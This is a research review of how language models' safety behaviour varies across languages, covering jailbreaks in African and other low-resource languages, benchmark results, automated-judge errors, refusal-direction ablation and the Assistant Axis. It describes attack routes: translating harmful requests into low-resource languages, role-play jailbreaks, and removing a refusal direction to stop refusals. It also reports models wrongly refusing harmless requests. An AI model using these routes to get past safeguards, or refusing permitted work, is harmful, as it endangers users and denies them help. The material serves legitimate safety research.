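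When native speakers corrected the translations and carried on the conversations themselves, the average compliance rate rose from 49% to 62% in Zulu and from 46% to 58% in Xhosa. Marx and Dunaiski conclude that translation quality decides whether such attacks succeed. However, the rate also rose in English, from 73% to 88%, where no translation was involved. The human testers could adapt to each reply, which may account for much of the increase in every language.

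### Why a missing refusal is not the same as harmful help

Suppose that researchers give a model 200 harmful requests in English and the same 200 in another language.

| Reply (invented figures) | English | Other language |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 180 (90%) | 110 (55%) |
| Deflects | 10 (5%) | 76 (38%) |
| Gives harmful help | 10 (5%) | 14 (7%) |

The refusal rate falls by 35 percentage points, but the rate of harmful help rises by only 2. A study that counted every reply other than a refusal as a safety failure would report failures on 45% of requests, while one that counted only harmful help would report almost no change.

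Neither figure is enough. If the model deflected because it did not understand, its harmful replies should be compared with the requests it did understand. Leaving out deflections gives

harmful help ÷ (harmful help + refusals),

which is 10/190, or 5%, in English and 14/124, or 11%, in the other language. On this measure, the risk has doubled. A better model might understand the other 76 requests, and it could then either refuse them or help. The calculation isn't a forecast, though, because the requests a model understands may be the simpler ones.

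Deng and colleagues found that Llama 2 Chat complied with harmful requests less often in low-resource languages (1.69%) than in medium-resource ones (4.55%). This doesn't necessarily mean it was safer in low-resource languages, because a third of its replies in them were irrelevant or incoherent.

### African languages and recent models

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a test built around this distinction. It covers English and seven African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, Swahili, Xhosa and Yoruba. GPT-4.1 labelled each reply as harmful help, a refusal or a deflection. The table shows results for some of the 16 models tested, averaged over three sets of harmful requests. The African figures exclude Xhosa because some of its results were missing.

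| Model | Harmful help: English | Harmful help: African | Refusal: English | Refusal: African | Deflection: English | Deflection: African |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8% | 9.3% | 90.7% | 83.1% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9% | 7.5% | 80.7% | 79.9% | 8.4% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.4% | 10.8% | 83.2% | 63.4% | 7.3% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9% | 32.6% | 81.0% | 43.4% | 5.0% | 24.0% |
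| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1% | 2.4% | 76.0% | 53.6% | 21.9% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 83.0% | 61.1% | 5.6% | 20.4% |
| Average of all 16 | 15.8% | 17.2% | 78.1% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 20.1% |

On average, refusals fell by 15.4 percentage points, deflections rose by 14.0 and harmful help rose by only 1.4. Akinode and colleagues conclude that African languages mainly increase deflection. This is true of the combined results, but results differed greatly between the three sets of requests. The rates of harmful help below are averages across the nine models for which the paper gives detailed results.

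| Source of the requests | English | African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Translated directly from an English test | 6% | 15% |
| Same test, adapted to African settings | 17% | 20% |
| Written for African settings | 22% | 20% |

The directly translated requests best isolate the effect of language because their content stays the same. Harmful help more than doubled on these requests, while refusals fell from 92% to 74%. About half of the lost refusals became harmful help rather than deflection.

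Models gave more harmful help on the other two sets, even in English. The adapted requests contain more specific details than the originals, and Akinode and colleagues discarded newly written requests that GPT-5.2 refused too easily. If a model already helps with many of the English versions, translation can't increase harmful responses as much. Combining the three sets therefore understates the effect of language on requests that models normally refuse. Including the other two sets does show that a test made only of translated English requests can miss harms that matter locally, such as forging the results of West African school exams.

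Models also differ more than the averages suggest. On the directly translated requests, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave harmful help 2% of the time in English, 11% in Swahili and 58% in Yoruba. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 2% of the time in English and 7% in Yoruba. Each rate comes from 100 requests, so small differences could be chance, but Haiku's increase from English to Yoruba is far too large to be.

A model can deflect a request that it understands. Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the harmful requests in English, a language it understands. The label covers any reply that neither helps nor openly refuses, which could include tactfully changing the subject. Vij and colleagues report that replies in French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi tended to avoid direct rejections, which would seem impolite. Some apparent deflections may therefore be polite refusals.

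### A small benchmark with large drops

Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, reports much larger drops in refusals for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model refused 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. These figures are approximate, and each language had only 14 requests, so one reply changes a rate by about 7 percentage points.

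The design can't show that language caused the drop. The English requests were direct, while those in the other languages were placed in local cultural settings. A program counted refusals mainly by searching for English phrases, so it could mistake a refusal written in Yoruba for compliance. It also had no category for deflections. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model from the same company, refused 53.6% of requests in the African languages that Akinode and colleagues tested but gave harmful help with only 2.4%. A test that sorted responses only into refusals and compliance would have counted the remaining 46.4% as compliance.

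Faruna also defines a score for how much of a model's English refusal behaviour is lost in a language *L*:

RCD(*L*) = 1 − *R*(*L*) / *R*(English),

where *R* is the refusal rate. With the rounded rates, the formula gives 0.61 for Igala, but the published score is 0.55. That is the simple difference between 90% and 35%, and the scores for the other languages follow the same pattern. The study is a reason to test these languages more thoroughly, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of the risk.

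### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on harmful requests, so researchers also need to test harmless ones. Akinode and colleagues translated 100 harmless requests that closely resemble harmful ones, such as one for a guide to getting an edge in online exams. On average, the eight models tested answered 40% of the requests helpfully in English, refused 48% and deflected 13%. In six African languages, they answered 32% helpfully, refused 40% and deflected 28%.

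The rate of wrongful refusal is high because the requests were chosen to be confusing, so it doesn't show how often models refuse ordinary questions. The comparison between languages is more useful. The same eight models refused 92% of the matching harmful requests in English and 74% in the African languages. The gap between refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests shrank from 44 percentage points in English to about 35 in the African languages, so the models still told the two kinds apart there, but less well.

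Speakers of these languages are also less likely to get a useful answer to a harmless request, mostly because the reply misses the point. Claude Haiku 4.5 deflected 12% of the harmless requests in English and 46% in each of Igbo, Chichewa and Yoruba.

### How far can automated judges be trusted?

Most of these rates come from automated judges, which make more errors in some languages than in others. Vij and colleagues' automated judge disagreed with human annotators on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. Disagreement was at most 5% in four of the ten languages, including English.

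The judge was too lenient on the Japanese replies. On one set of 400 replies from the first model, human annotators found 81 unacceptable and the judge found 41. For the second model, the numbers were 30 and 11. The judge never rejected a reply that the humans accepted. Across languages, its most common mistake was to accept a reply that opened with a warning and then gave harmful information. A study that relied on this judge would have missed about half of the first model's unacceptable Japanese replies and nearly two-thirds of the second's.

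Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label five models' replies to 50 harmful requests in each of six African languages. Their judge model, GPT-4.1, matched the majority label 80% of the time in Swahili but only 57% in Amharic and 58% in Igbo. Newer judges agreed with the human labels only slightly more often overall, with Gemini 3.5 at 69.5% and Claude Opus 5 at 68.2%, compared with 65.1% for GPT-4.1.

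The human annotators also found more harmful help than the judge did. They found it in 32.7% of the replies, while the judge's average for the same five models on the full test was about 18%. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 25.7% and 9.3%. The judge's errors may not explain the whole difference, because the 50 requests may have been harder than the rest. The annotators did not label English replies, so it is unclear how much of the extra harmful help is specific to African languages. Still, the small increases measured by automated judges for leading models could be too low.

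Even with human labels, the ranking of languages depends on the measure. The annotators found harmful help in 29.2% of Swahili replies and 21.6% of Amharic ones, which makes Amharic look safer. But the models refused 61.6% of the Swahili requests and only 15.2% of the Amharic ones. They deflected most of the remaining Amharic requests.

Human labels aren't a perfect standard. In the joint test, four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. Vij and colleagues suggest grading replies on several levels, since many are neither clearly safe nor clearly harmful.

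### Which explanations fit?

Uneven training across languages is the explanation that best fits the harmful replies. SeaLLM-v2, which its developers trained further on Southeast Asian languages, complied with 4.44% of the MultiJail requests in Thai, compared with 18.10% for ChatGPT. In Bengali and Swahili, which were not part of that training, it complied with 26.03% and 30.48%. The amount of text available in a language is only a rough guide to how safe a model will be in it, since developers could have plenty of Japanese web text but few Japanese examples of refusals. This could explain why protection against jailbreaks was weak in Japanese and Korean.

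Many of the deflections occurred because models did not understand the request. Amharic has about as much text available as Hausa, but models deflected far more often in Amharic. Akinode and colleagues suspect the cause is its Ge'ez script, which models split into many more tokens than Latin script. Models also deflected less often when requests mixed an African language with English, as bilingual speakers often do, and they did not consistently give more harmful help. The English words evidently helped models recognise and refuse some requests that they would otherwise have deflected.

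Misunderstanding explains the harmful help less well, and better understanding can make a model less safe. Between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3, deflections of the African-written requests in Amharic fell sharply, but harmful help rose from 13.1% to 18.4%.

The results give little support to the idea that a language elicits a more permissive character. If Yoruba did this, we would expect both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to become much more willing to help with harmful requests in Yoruba, but only Haiku did. Both models may have learned such a character, with post-training suppressing it more thoroughly in Opus. But then the difference between the models would come from how well their safety training covers Yoruba, which is also the single-character account's explanation.

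## Does refusal work through the same mechanism in every language?

In languages where a model refuses reliably, its refusals seem to depend on one shared mechanism. Where it rarely refuses, that mechanism usually still exists, but harmful requests often activate it too weakly to produce a refusal. There is less evidence for languages with very little text, such as Bashkir and Twi, where some models may not understand the requests well enough to recognise harm. Almost all of these results come from open-weight models, many of them small and from 2024, because outside researchers can't examine the activations of commercial models.

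### How researchers find and test a refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues developed the standard method in English in 2024. Researchers give a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record its activations when it has read each request and is about to reply. They average the activations over each set and subtract one average from the other:

*r* = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

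Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which averaged (5, 3) on harmful requests and (1, 3) on harmless ones. The refusal direction would be the difference between these averages, (4, 0), because only the first number changes with harmfulness. Real activations have thousands of numbers. Because a network also has dozens of layers, researchers compute many candidate directions and keep the one that affects refusal most.

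The subtraction alone shows only a correlation. Harmful requests mention weapons and fraud more often than harmless ones do, so *r* could reflect their subject matter and have no effect on refusal. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model runs. If they remove the part along *r* and the model stops refusing, its refusals depended on *r*. If they add *r* and the model refuses requests it would otherwise answer, even harmless ones, *r* can also cause refusal.

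The same test works across languages. If removing a direction computed from English requests also stops the model from refusing requests in Thai, refusal in the two languages relies on at least part of the same mechanism. Researchers also compare directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular and −1 for opposite.

### Nearly parallel directions in 14 languages

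In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran this test in 14 languages. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English requests into the other 13, including Arabic, Japanese, Polish and Yoruba.

Removing the English refusal direction sharply increased compliance with harmful requests in every language where the models had refused reliably. Removing directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai had the same effect, and compliance in the other languages approached or exceeded 90%. Adding the English direction reduced compliance, and Gemma 2 then complied with none of the harmful requests in most languages. Wang and colleagues found that the directions were nearly parallel across languages, which explains why a direction from one language worked in others.

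Yoruba was the exception. Gemma already complied with 57% of the harmful Yoruba requests. Removing the English direction raised compliance to 87%, but adding it lowered compliance only to 28%.

If the direction is shared, something else must explain why models refuse less in some languages. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests in those languages. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from others of its own kind with its distance from the other kind. A score near 1 means the two kinds form tight clusters that are far apart, and a score near 0 means the clusters overlap.

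| Language | Llama 3.1 8B: compliance | Llama 3.1 8B: separation | Gemma 2 9B: compliance | Gemma 2 9B: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 | 0.4% | 0.31 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 | 1.4% | 0.29 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 | 3.1% | 0.28 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 | 56.6% | 0.23 |

Both models separate harmful from harmless requests best in English, but the separation scores don't predict compliance well. Llama scores less than half as high in German as in English, yet it refuses nearly all harmful requests in both languages. It scores higher in Yoruba than in German, although it complies with most harmful Yoruba requests. Wang and colleagues attribute the Yoruba score to harmful requests that cluster tightly but lie close to the harmless ones.

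Another test better supports the researchers' explanation. The activations for harmful requests that models answered lay between those for refused requests and those for harmless ones. When the researchers shifted these activations towards those for refused requests, the models refused nearly all of the harmful requests they had previously answered.

### How a shared mechanism can fail

A model can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and still fail to refuse the harmful ones. As an invented example, take a model that scores each request by how far its activation lies along the refusal direction, and refuses when the score is above 6. In English, harmful requests score about 10 and harmless ones about 2, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. In Yoruba, harmful requests score about 5 and harmless ones about −1. The scores still separate the two kinds of request, but both are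 below 6, so the model refuses neither.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* reports this pattern in three models and 23 languages. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The researchers took a harmfulness direction from ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. In most languages, a random harmful request scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages, so fewer reached the range where the models refuse.

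Two further results fit the threshold explanation. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to reset the threshold and identify harmful requests better. Adding the direction also restored many refusals, though low-resource languages needed more of it. But even then the models answered some harmful requests, so a weak signal doesn't explain every failure.

These results can be consistent with those of Wang and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because the two studies measure separation differently. The silhouette score uses distances in the whole activation space, where differences in topic and wording can outweigh a difference in harmfulness. Scoring requests along a single direction ignores those other differences. Harmful and harmless requests can therefore overlap by the first measure but remain distinguishable by the second.

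In both studies, the harmful requests come from safety tests and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions, so the two sets also differ in subject matter. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) avoided this problem by pairing each harmful request with a closely matched harmless one. It studied Sarvam-30B, a reasoning model built for English and the major Indian languages. The harmfulness directions in English and five Indian languages were still nearly parallel in the middle of the network, with a cosine similarity of about 0.90. The difference between harmful and harmless requests was smaller in the Indian languages, at 22 to 25 units compared with 37 in English.

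Strengthening this signal made the model refuse 65% of the harmful Indian-language requests that it had previously answered, but only 4% of the harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals for about 13% of the harmful requests. The signal's effect on refusal therefore isn't just a result of disturbing the network.

Kompella and Mahajan also found differences between languages later in the network. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many specialised subnetworks, called experts. For each language, Kompella and Mahajan identified the ten experts in each layer whose use was most closely related to harmfulness. In the middle of the network, each Indian language shared five to seven of these experts with English, but by the last layer it shared at most two. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, showed a similar pattern.

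This suggests that the mechanism is only partly shared across languages. Models may recognise harm in the same way but use different components to turn that recognition into a refusal. The evidence that the components differ in this way is only correlational, because Kompella and Mahajan did not show that the differences in experts cause the missing refusals. Sarvam-30B wrote most of its reasoning in Latin letters, apparently in English, when working in Indian languages, so models that don't reason this way may behave differently.

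### Bashkir, Tajik and a misleading success

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' test. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) tested Belarusian, Tajik and Bashkir, a Turkic language with about 1.1 million native speakers in Russia. The study used Qwen2.5-14B, a 2024 model, which complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik.

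It is hard to show that removing a direction weakens refusal when a model rarely refuses to begin with. The model complied with 88% of Bashkir requests before Ivanova removed the Bashkir direction and 72% afterwards, so removing it made the model refuse more often. Without the 88% baseline, the 72% figure would suggest that the direction had controlled refusal.

Ivanova corrects for the starting point with a normalised effect:

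Δ = (after − before) / (1 − before).

Here "before" and "after" are the compliance rates. The result is 1 if every remaining refusal disappears, 0 if nothing changes and negative if refusals increase. For the Bashkir direction on Bashkir requests, it is

(0.72 − 0.88) / (1 − 0.88) = −0.16 / 0.12 ≈ −1.3.

The value is below −1 because the refusal rate started low and rose by more than its starting value.

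The table gives the normalised effect for every combination, calculated from Ivanova's compliance rates. Each column heading shows the compliance rate before any direction was removed.

| Direction from | English requests (4.9%) | Belarusian requests (24.7%) | Bashkir requests (87.9%) | Tajik requests (92.0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
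| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Removing the English direction eliminated most of the few refusals that remained in Bashkir and Tajik, while removing those languages' own directions had no reliable effect on refusals in either language. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages with very few refusals don't reliably control refusal in any language, but this is too strong for Tajik. Removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English, so it evidently contains part of the shared direction.

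Adding the English direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Harmful and harmless requests were also more clearly separated in Belarusian (silhouette score 0.169) than in Tajik (0.065) or Bashkir (0.046). The score was 0.356 in English and 0.085 in Yoruba.

The method itself may produce poor directions in languages where a model rarely refuses. Ivanova followed a procedure from Wang and colleagues that drops harmful requests the model shows little sign of refusing, then calculates the averages from the rest. In Tajik, this could leave few examples. The signal may also lie in layers other than the one Ivanova used for the main comparison. The Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to the English one in that layer, but the two were more alike in later layers. For Tajik, the similarity to English was greatest in earlier layers.

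The high compliance rates should also be read with caution, because the study counts every reply that isn't a refusal as compliance, including deflections. In Belarusian, compliance was about 24%, but a separate measure of successful attacks gave 16%. The machine translations add further uncertainty. Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir.

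### Conflicting results in African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion about Amharic, Hausa, Swahili and Twi, a language of Ghana. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each language *L*, they calculated how much of the English refusal direction also appeared in that language's own direction:

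retained share = (*r*(English) · *r*(*L*)) / (*r*(English) · *r*(English)).

The dot is the product of two directions, which is larger the more they point the same way. A share of 100% would mean the language had the full English signal, and a negative share means its direction points partly the opposite way. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, the share for directly translated requests was between about −7% and 9%. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at 27%. Oppong and colleagues take this as strong evidence against a universal representation of harm in these languages.

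Their choice of harmless requests makes the result hard to interpret. They translated the harmful requests from one English safety test, but English, Twi and Amharic each had a separate dataset of harmless requests, while Hausa and Swahili shared one. The Twi examples came from a collection of parallel English and Twi sentences. Subtracting one average from the other would capture differences in style and topic as well as in harm, and those style and topic differences would vary between languages. This could make the directions look unrelated even if the model recognised harm in the same way in each language.

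The same problem affects another of their findings. They compared direct translations with versions that native speakers had adapted to local culture, and found similarities of 0.95 to 0.996 between the two resulting directions. Both calculations subtract the same average for harmless prompts, so the directions would tend to look alike anyway.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* covers two of the same models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and two of the same languages, Amharic and Swahili. It used the same harmless requests in every language and found that the shared direction still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones far better than chance. Its result deserves more weight than that of Oppong and colleagues, especially since they did not alter any activations to test what their directions control.

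The study's clearest evidence concerns comprehension. Asked in Twi how to make an offensive joke, Qwen2.5-7B replied in French that the question seemed to be in Wolof. The study also cites a Swahili reply from Mistral as a case where the model understood a harmful request and complied, but according to the note beside that example, the model failed to understand one version of the request and had only a limited understanding of the other.

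Faruna (2026), in *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages*, tried to restore refusals in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala by strengthening the English direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, refusals rose by 96 to 100 percentage points. One annotator checked a sample and judged 92% of the apparent refusals in Yoruba and 84% in Igala to be genuine. If these figures are right, the English mechanism can produce refusals in languages where the model almost never refuses on its own. But the study didn't measure how often the 70B model then refused harmless requests, so the increase may not have been limited to harmful ones. Llama 3 8B refused nearly all harmless requests under the same method. In the smaller models, most apparent refusals were only statements that the model wasn't sure of the language.

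Faruna also reports that the English direction fails in Arabic, which would conflict with Wang and colleagues' findings. But the two studies disagree about Arabic even before any intervention. Faruna found that Qwen2.5-7B refused 11% of harmful Arabic requests, while Wang and colleagues found that it complied with only 16.3%. Different requests or different ways of detecting refusals could explain the disagreement, so it isn't yet clear that Arabic is an exception.

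### One mechanism weakly reached, or none?

The results from Bashkir and Tajik could mean either that prompts in these languages activate the shared refusal mechanism only weakly, or that the model has no real refusal mechanism for these languages and its occasional refusals have some other cause.

The occasional refusals in Bashkir and Tajik are the best evidence for a shared mechanism. Going by Ivanova's rates, Qwen2.5-14B refused about 69 of 572 harmful requests in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik, but only about 13 and 5 after the English direction was removed. Most of those refusals should have survived if they came from something specific to each language. General damage to the model probably doesn't explain the drop, because removing the Bashkir direction increased refusals.

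The cause is less clear for the requests that the model answered. Adding the English direction can restore about half of the missing refusals, but it can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the restored refusals don't show that the model had detected the harm. Researchers could test this by scoring harmful and harmless requests in Bashkir and Tajik along the English direction. If the harmful ones still score higher, the signal is present but too weak to trigger refusal. If they don't, the refusal mechanism works but receives no signal in those languages to trigger it.

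Either result would fit uneven training or poor understanding better than a separate, more permissive character. Such a character could recognise harm as clearly in Yoruba as in English and comply anyway. In the languages where researchers have measured it, the signal of harm usually weakens along with the refusals. But several characters could still share one refusal mechanism if it works like a filter on whatever the model says. Testing that requires other measurements, such as the Assistant Axis, which tracks the assistant persona more broadly.

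## Is the assistant persona represented the same way in every language?

A model's internal representation of the assistant persona is only partly the same across languages. Most of the evidence comes from one model, Qwen3-32B. The direction that separates its default assistant from other roles is similar in English and Spanish, but much less similar in English and Swahili. The Swahili direction is still far closer to the English one than an unrelated direction would be, and most languages' directions seem to carry similar content. The differences could mean that the model has learned a somewhat different assistant in each language, or that it writes and role-plays less well in some of them.

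### What languages share inside a model

Yoo and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 as evidence that models represent concepts partly in a form shared across languages. In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another, and found that a concept's representation can be partly separate from the output language. A model could then use much the same activations for "book" whether it writes "livre" or "Buch". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues found some structure that is shared across languages and some that is specific to each language.

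The language itself is also easy to detect in a model's activations. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Language Directions in Multilingual LLMs*, could identify it immediately after the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. In five of the six models they tested, a linear classifier did about as well as a more complex one.

For many concepts, the shared part is very large, at least in languages with plenty of text. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) studied 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as compassion and cruelty or admitting an error and hiding it. They had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, in English, German, Mandarin, Russian and Spanish. They then derived a direction for each pair from the difference in average activations, as researchers do for refusal.

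The direction from four of the languages had a typical cosine similarity of about 0.95 with the direction from the fifth alone, in each of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. It also separated the two kinds of story in the fifth language almost perfectly. These results don't show how well concepts carry over to low-resource languages, because the study included none.

### How researchers find the Assistant Axis

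The Assistant Axis is a direction of the same kind, but it contrasts the assistant with other characters. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, derived it in English for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

1. They gave each model instructions to play 275 roles, including consultant, bard and ghost. They wrote five instructions for each role and combined them with 240 questions, which gave 1,200 replies per role. The questions were ones that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
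2. A language model judged how fully each reply expressed the role. The researchers dropped the replies that didn't express it and averaged the activations over the rest.
3. They asked the same questions with no role, or with an instruction to respond normally. The average activation in these replies is the model's default state.

The axis is the difference between the two:

*a* = (mean activation in the default state) − (mean activation across fully played roles).

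Lu and colleagues identified an "assistant axis", a direction in a model's activations that points from the average role towards the assistant. They also found that, in all three models, the main difference between roles ran from fantastical characters at one end to evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other, with the default assistant close to the evaluators. Steering towards the assistant reinforced helpful and harmless behaviour. Steering away made the models more likely to identify as someone else, and strong steering often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

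The axis already exists in base models, where it mainly promotes helpful human characters such as consultants and coaches. Post-training therefore seems to build on a type of character that the model learned in pretraining, in line with the persona selection model.

### The axis in 31 languages

Yoo and colleagues repeated the procedure in English and 30 other languages, mainly with Qwen3-32B. They used 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated. The smaller sample was adequate in English, where their axis had a similarity of 0.964 to the one Lu and colleagues published.

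The similarity between each language's axis and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. It averaged 0.846 for high-resource languages, 0.777 for medium-resource ones and 0.577 for low-resource ones.

Yoo and colleagues also measured the length of the axis, which shows how far apart the default assistant and the other roles are. They measured the position of the default state on the English axis as well, which shows how close the model's ordinary replies come to the English assistant. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with a language's share of Common Crawl pages.

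| Property | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the English axis | 0.774 | 0.834 | 0.482 |
| Length of the axis | 0.904 | 0.835 | 0.529 |
| Default state's position on the English axis | 0.831 | 0.862 | 0.657 |

The pattern is as clear in Gemma as in Qwen but weaker in Llama, though all nine correlations are statistically significant. Yoo and colleagues ran most of their further analyses only on Qwen, so the replication is partial.

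Lu and colleagues proposed activation capping, a safeguard meant to keep a model from drifting into another persona by raising any activation that falls below a minimum position on the Assistant Axis. With a minimum calibrated in English, Qwen's average default state was above it in English and below it in all 30 other languages. The safeguard would therefore change an ordinary English reply little, but it would alter ordinary replies in languages such as Thai, with the largest changes in low-resource languages.

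Yoo and colleagues also found that, during a role-play jailbreak, steering away from the assistant persona along a language's own axis produced slightly more harmful help than steering along the English axis.

### How large are the differences?

The Spanish axis is about 24 degrees from the English one, and the Swahili axis is about 68 degrees from it. Unrelated directions would be about 90 degrees apart.

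Some of this difference is random, because a model's replies vary from run to run. Two independent English runs agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili runs at 0.886. The standard correction divides the measured similarity by the square root of the product of these two figures:

0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) ≈ 0.41.

That is still an angle of about 66 degrees, so random variation explains very little. However, the correction can't remove systematic errors, such as a poor Swahili translation or a judge that misreads Swahili, because they would affect both runs in the same way.

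The Swahili and English axes are still much more similar than two random directions would be. In a space with *d* dimensions, the similarity between two random directions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√*d*. Qwen3-32B's activations have about 5,000 dimensions, so random directions would usually score within about 0.03 of zero.

Comparing the axes with random directions is a weak test, because real activations tend to vary more in some directions than others. Scherbakov and colleagues provide a more realistic comparison. In their models, random sets of concepts had an average similarity of about 0.07. In Qwen3-8B, concepts from the same family averaged 0.38 for creativity and imagination, 0.42 for caution and safety and 0.76 for cooperation and compromise. The same concept in two languages scored about 0.95, so the Swahili and English axes are more like two related concepts than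 one concept in two languages. The comparison is rough because the model is smaller and the method is different.

The experimental design may also explain part of the similarity between axes. In every language, the role-playing replies followed an instruction to play a role, while the default replies in Yoo and colleagues' study followed no such instruction. If this difference leaves a trace in the activations, it would make all the axes look more alike, regardless of how the model represents the assistant.

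The size of the gap depends on the method too. Yoo and colleagues tried a second method that contrasts the assistant with only five of the roles least like it. The average similarity to English rose to 0.918 in high-resource languages, 0.860 in medium-resource ones and 0.713 in low-resource ones. The order stayed the same, but the low-resource axes were about 45 degrees from English on average, down from about 55.

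Another of their figures suggests that the languages don't each have a separate assistant persona. Excluding Chinese, which is an exception, the axes of the 29 other non-English languages had an average similarity of 0.785 to one another. If each axis were the English one plus a deviation unrelated to those of other languages, the similarity between any two would be the product of their similarities to English, or about 0.56 on average. These languages must therefore share much of what distinguishes them from English.

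Yoo and colleagues don't explain this shared difference. The model may have one version of the assistant for English and another, fairly uniform one for most other languages. The difference may instead come from the translations. The English prompts were originals, while a single model translated each one into all 30 languages at once and may have given the translations a common style.

### One assistant or many?

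In their abstract, Yoo and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't have a single assistant representation across languages. In their discussion, they make the milder claim that the representation is partly shared, which the evidence supports better.

Most of the axes still appear to represent an assistant. Yoo and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which estimates the words a direction makes a model more likely to produce. The word that best matched the axis was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the 31 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four others. With a second method, they found explanatory, encyclopaedic phrasing at the assistant's end of the axis in 28 languages and poetic language at the other end in 24. A third method gave nothing interpretable in any language, so these interpretations are rough.

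The axes also describe how a model writes more than what it values. A model could give advice in plain expository prose in both Korean and English but recommend confrontation less often in Korean. The two axes might then be nearly parallel even though the advice was different. The axes could also differ when the values are the same, because each axis depends partly on how the model plays roles such as a shaman, a soldier or a hacker in that language.

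How well the model handles a language may therefore explain part of the result. Qwen fully played the role in 82% of replies in high-resource languages, 68% in medium-resource ones and 38% in low-resource ones. If its replies as a shaman in Swahili are much like its ordinary Swahili replies, the axis will be short and its direction less distinct.

Yoo and colleagues used only the replies that the judge classed as full role-play. The correlations barely changed when they included every reply, so the uneven number of usable replies wasn't the cause. Weaker role-play could still be the cause, because under the judge's instructions, not mentioning being an AI is a sign of full role-play, and a bland reply can meet that standard.

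A stronger check uses only the default state, which involves no role-playing. This state was also less similar to the English default state in languages with a smaller share of web text, with a correlation of 0.865, so poor role-play can't be the whole explanation. But the average activation over Swahili replies also reflects the language itself and any awkwardness in the replies, so this check doesn't isolate the persona.

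Another possible cause is how the model splits text into tokens. The more tokens it needed for a given length of text in a language, the less that language's axis resembled the English one. This correlation (−0.875) was stronger than the one with web share. When Yoo and colleagues included both factors in one analysis, each still predicted similarity, to about the same extent. Closeness of vocabulary to English had no significant effect once they accounted for web share.

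The pattern may not be specific to the assistant. Yoo and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2025), who found that probing directions, which researchers use to detect information in activations, are also less similar in lower-resource languages. Researchers could test this by measuring a direction unrelated to character, such as past versus present tense, in the same model and 31 languages. If its similarity to English fell just as steeply, the Assistant Axis results would be weak evidence about the assistant in particular.

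Yoo and colleagues suggest that their results could help explain why jailbreaks succeed more often in low-resource languages. In these languages, the default state is already closer to the role-playing end of the English axis, so a smaller shift might be enough to move the model out of character. Consistent with this, activations in successful jailbreaks moved less from the default state in low-resource languages (0.057 of their typical size) than in high-resource ones (0.080).

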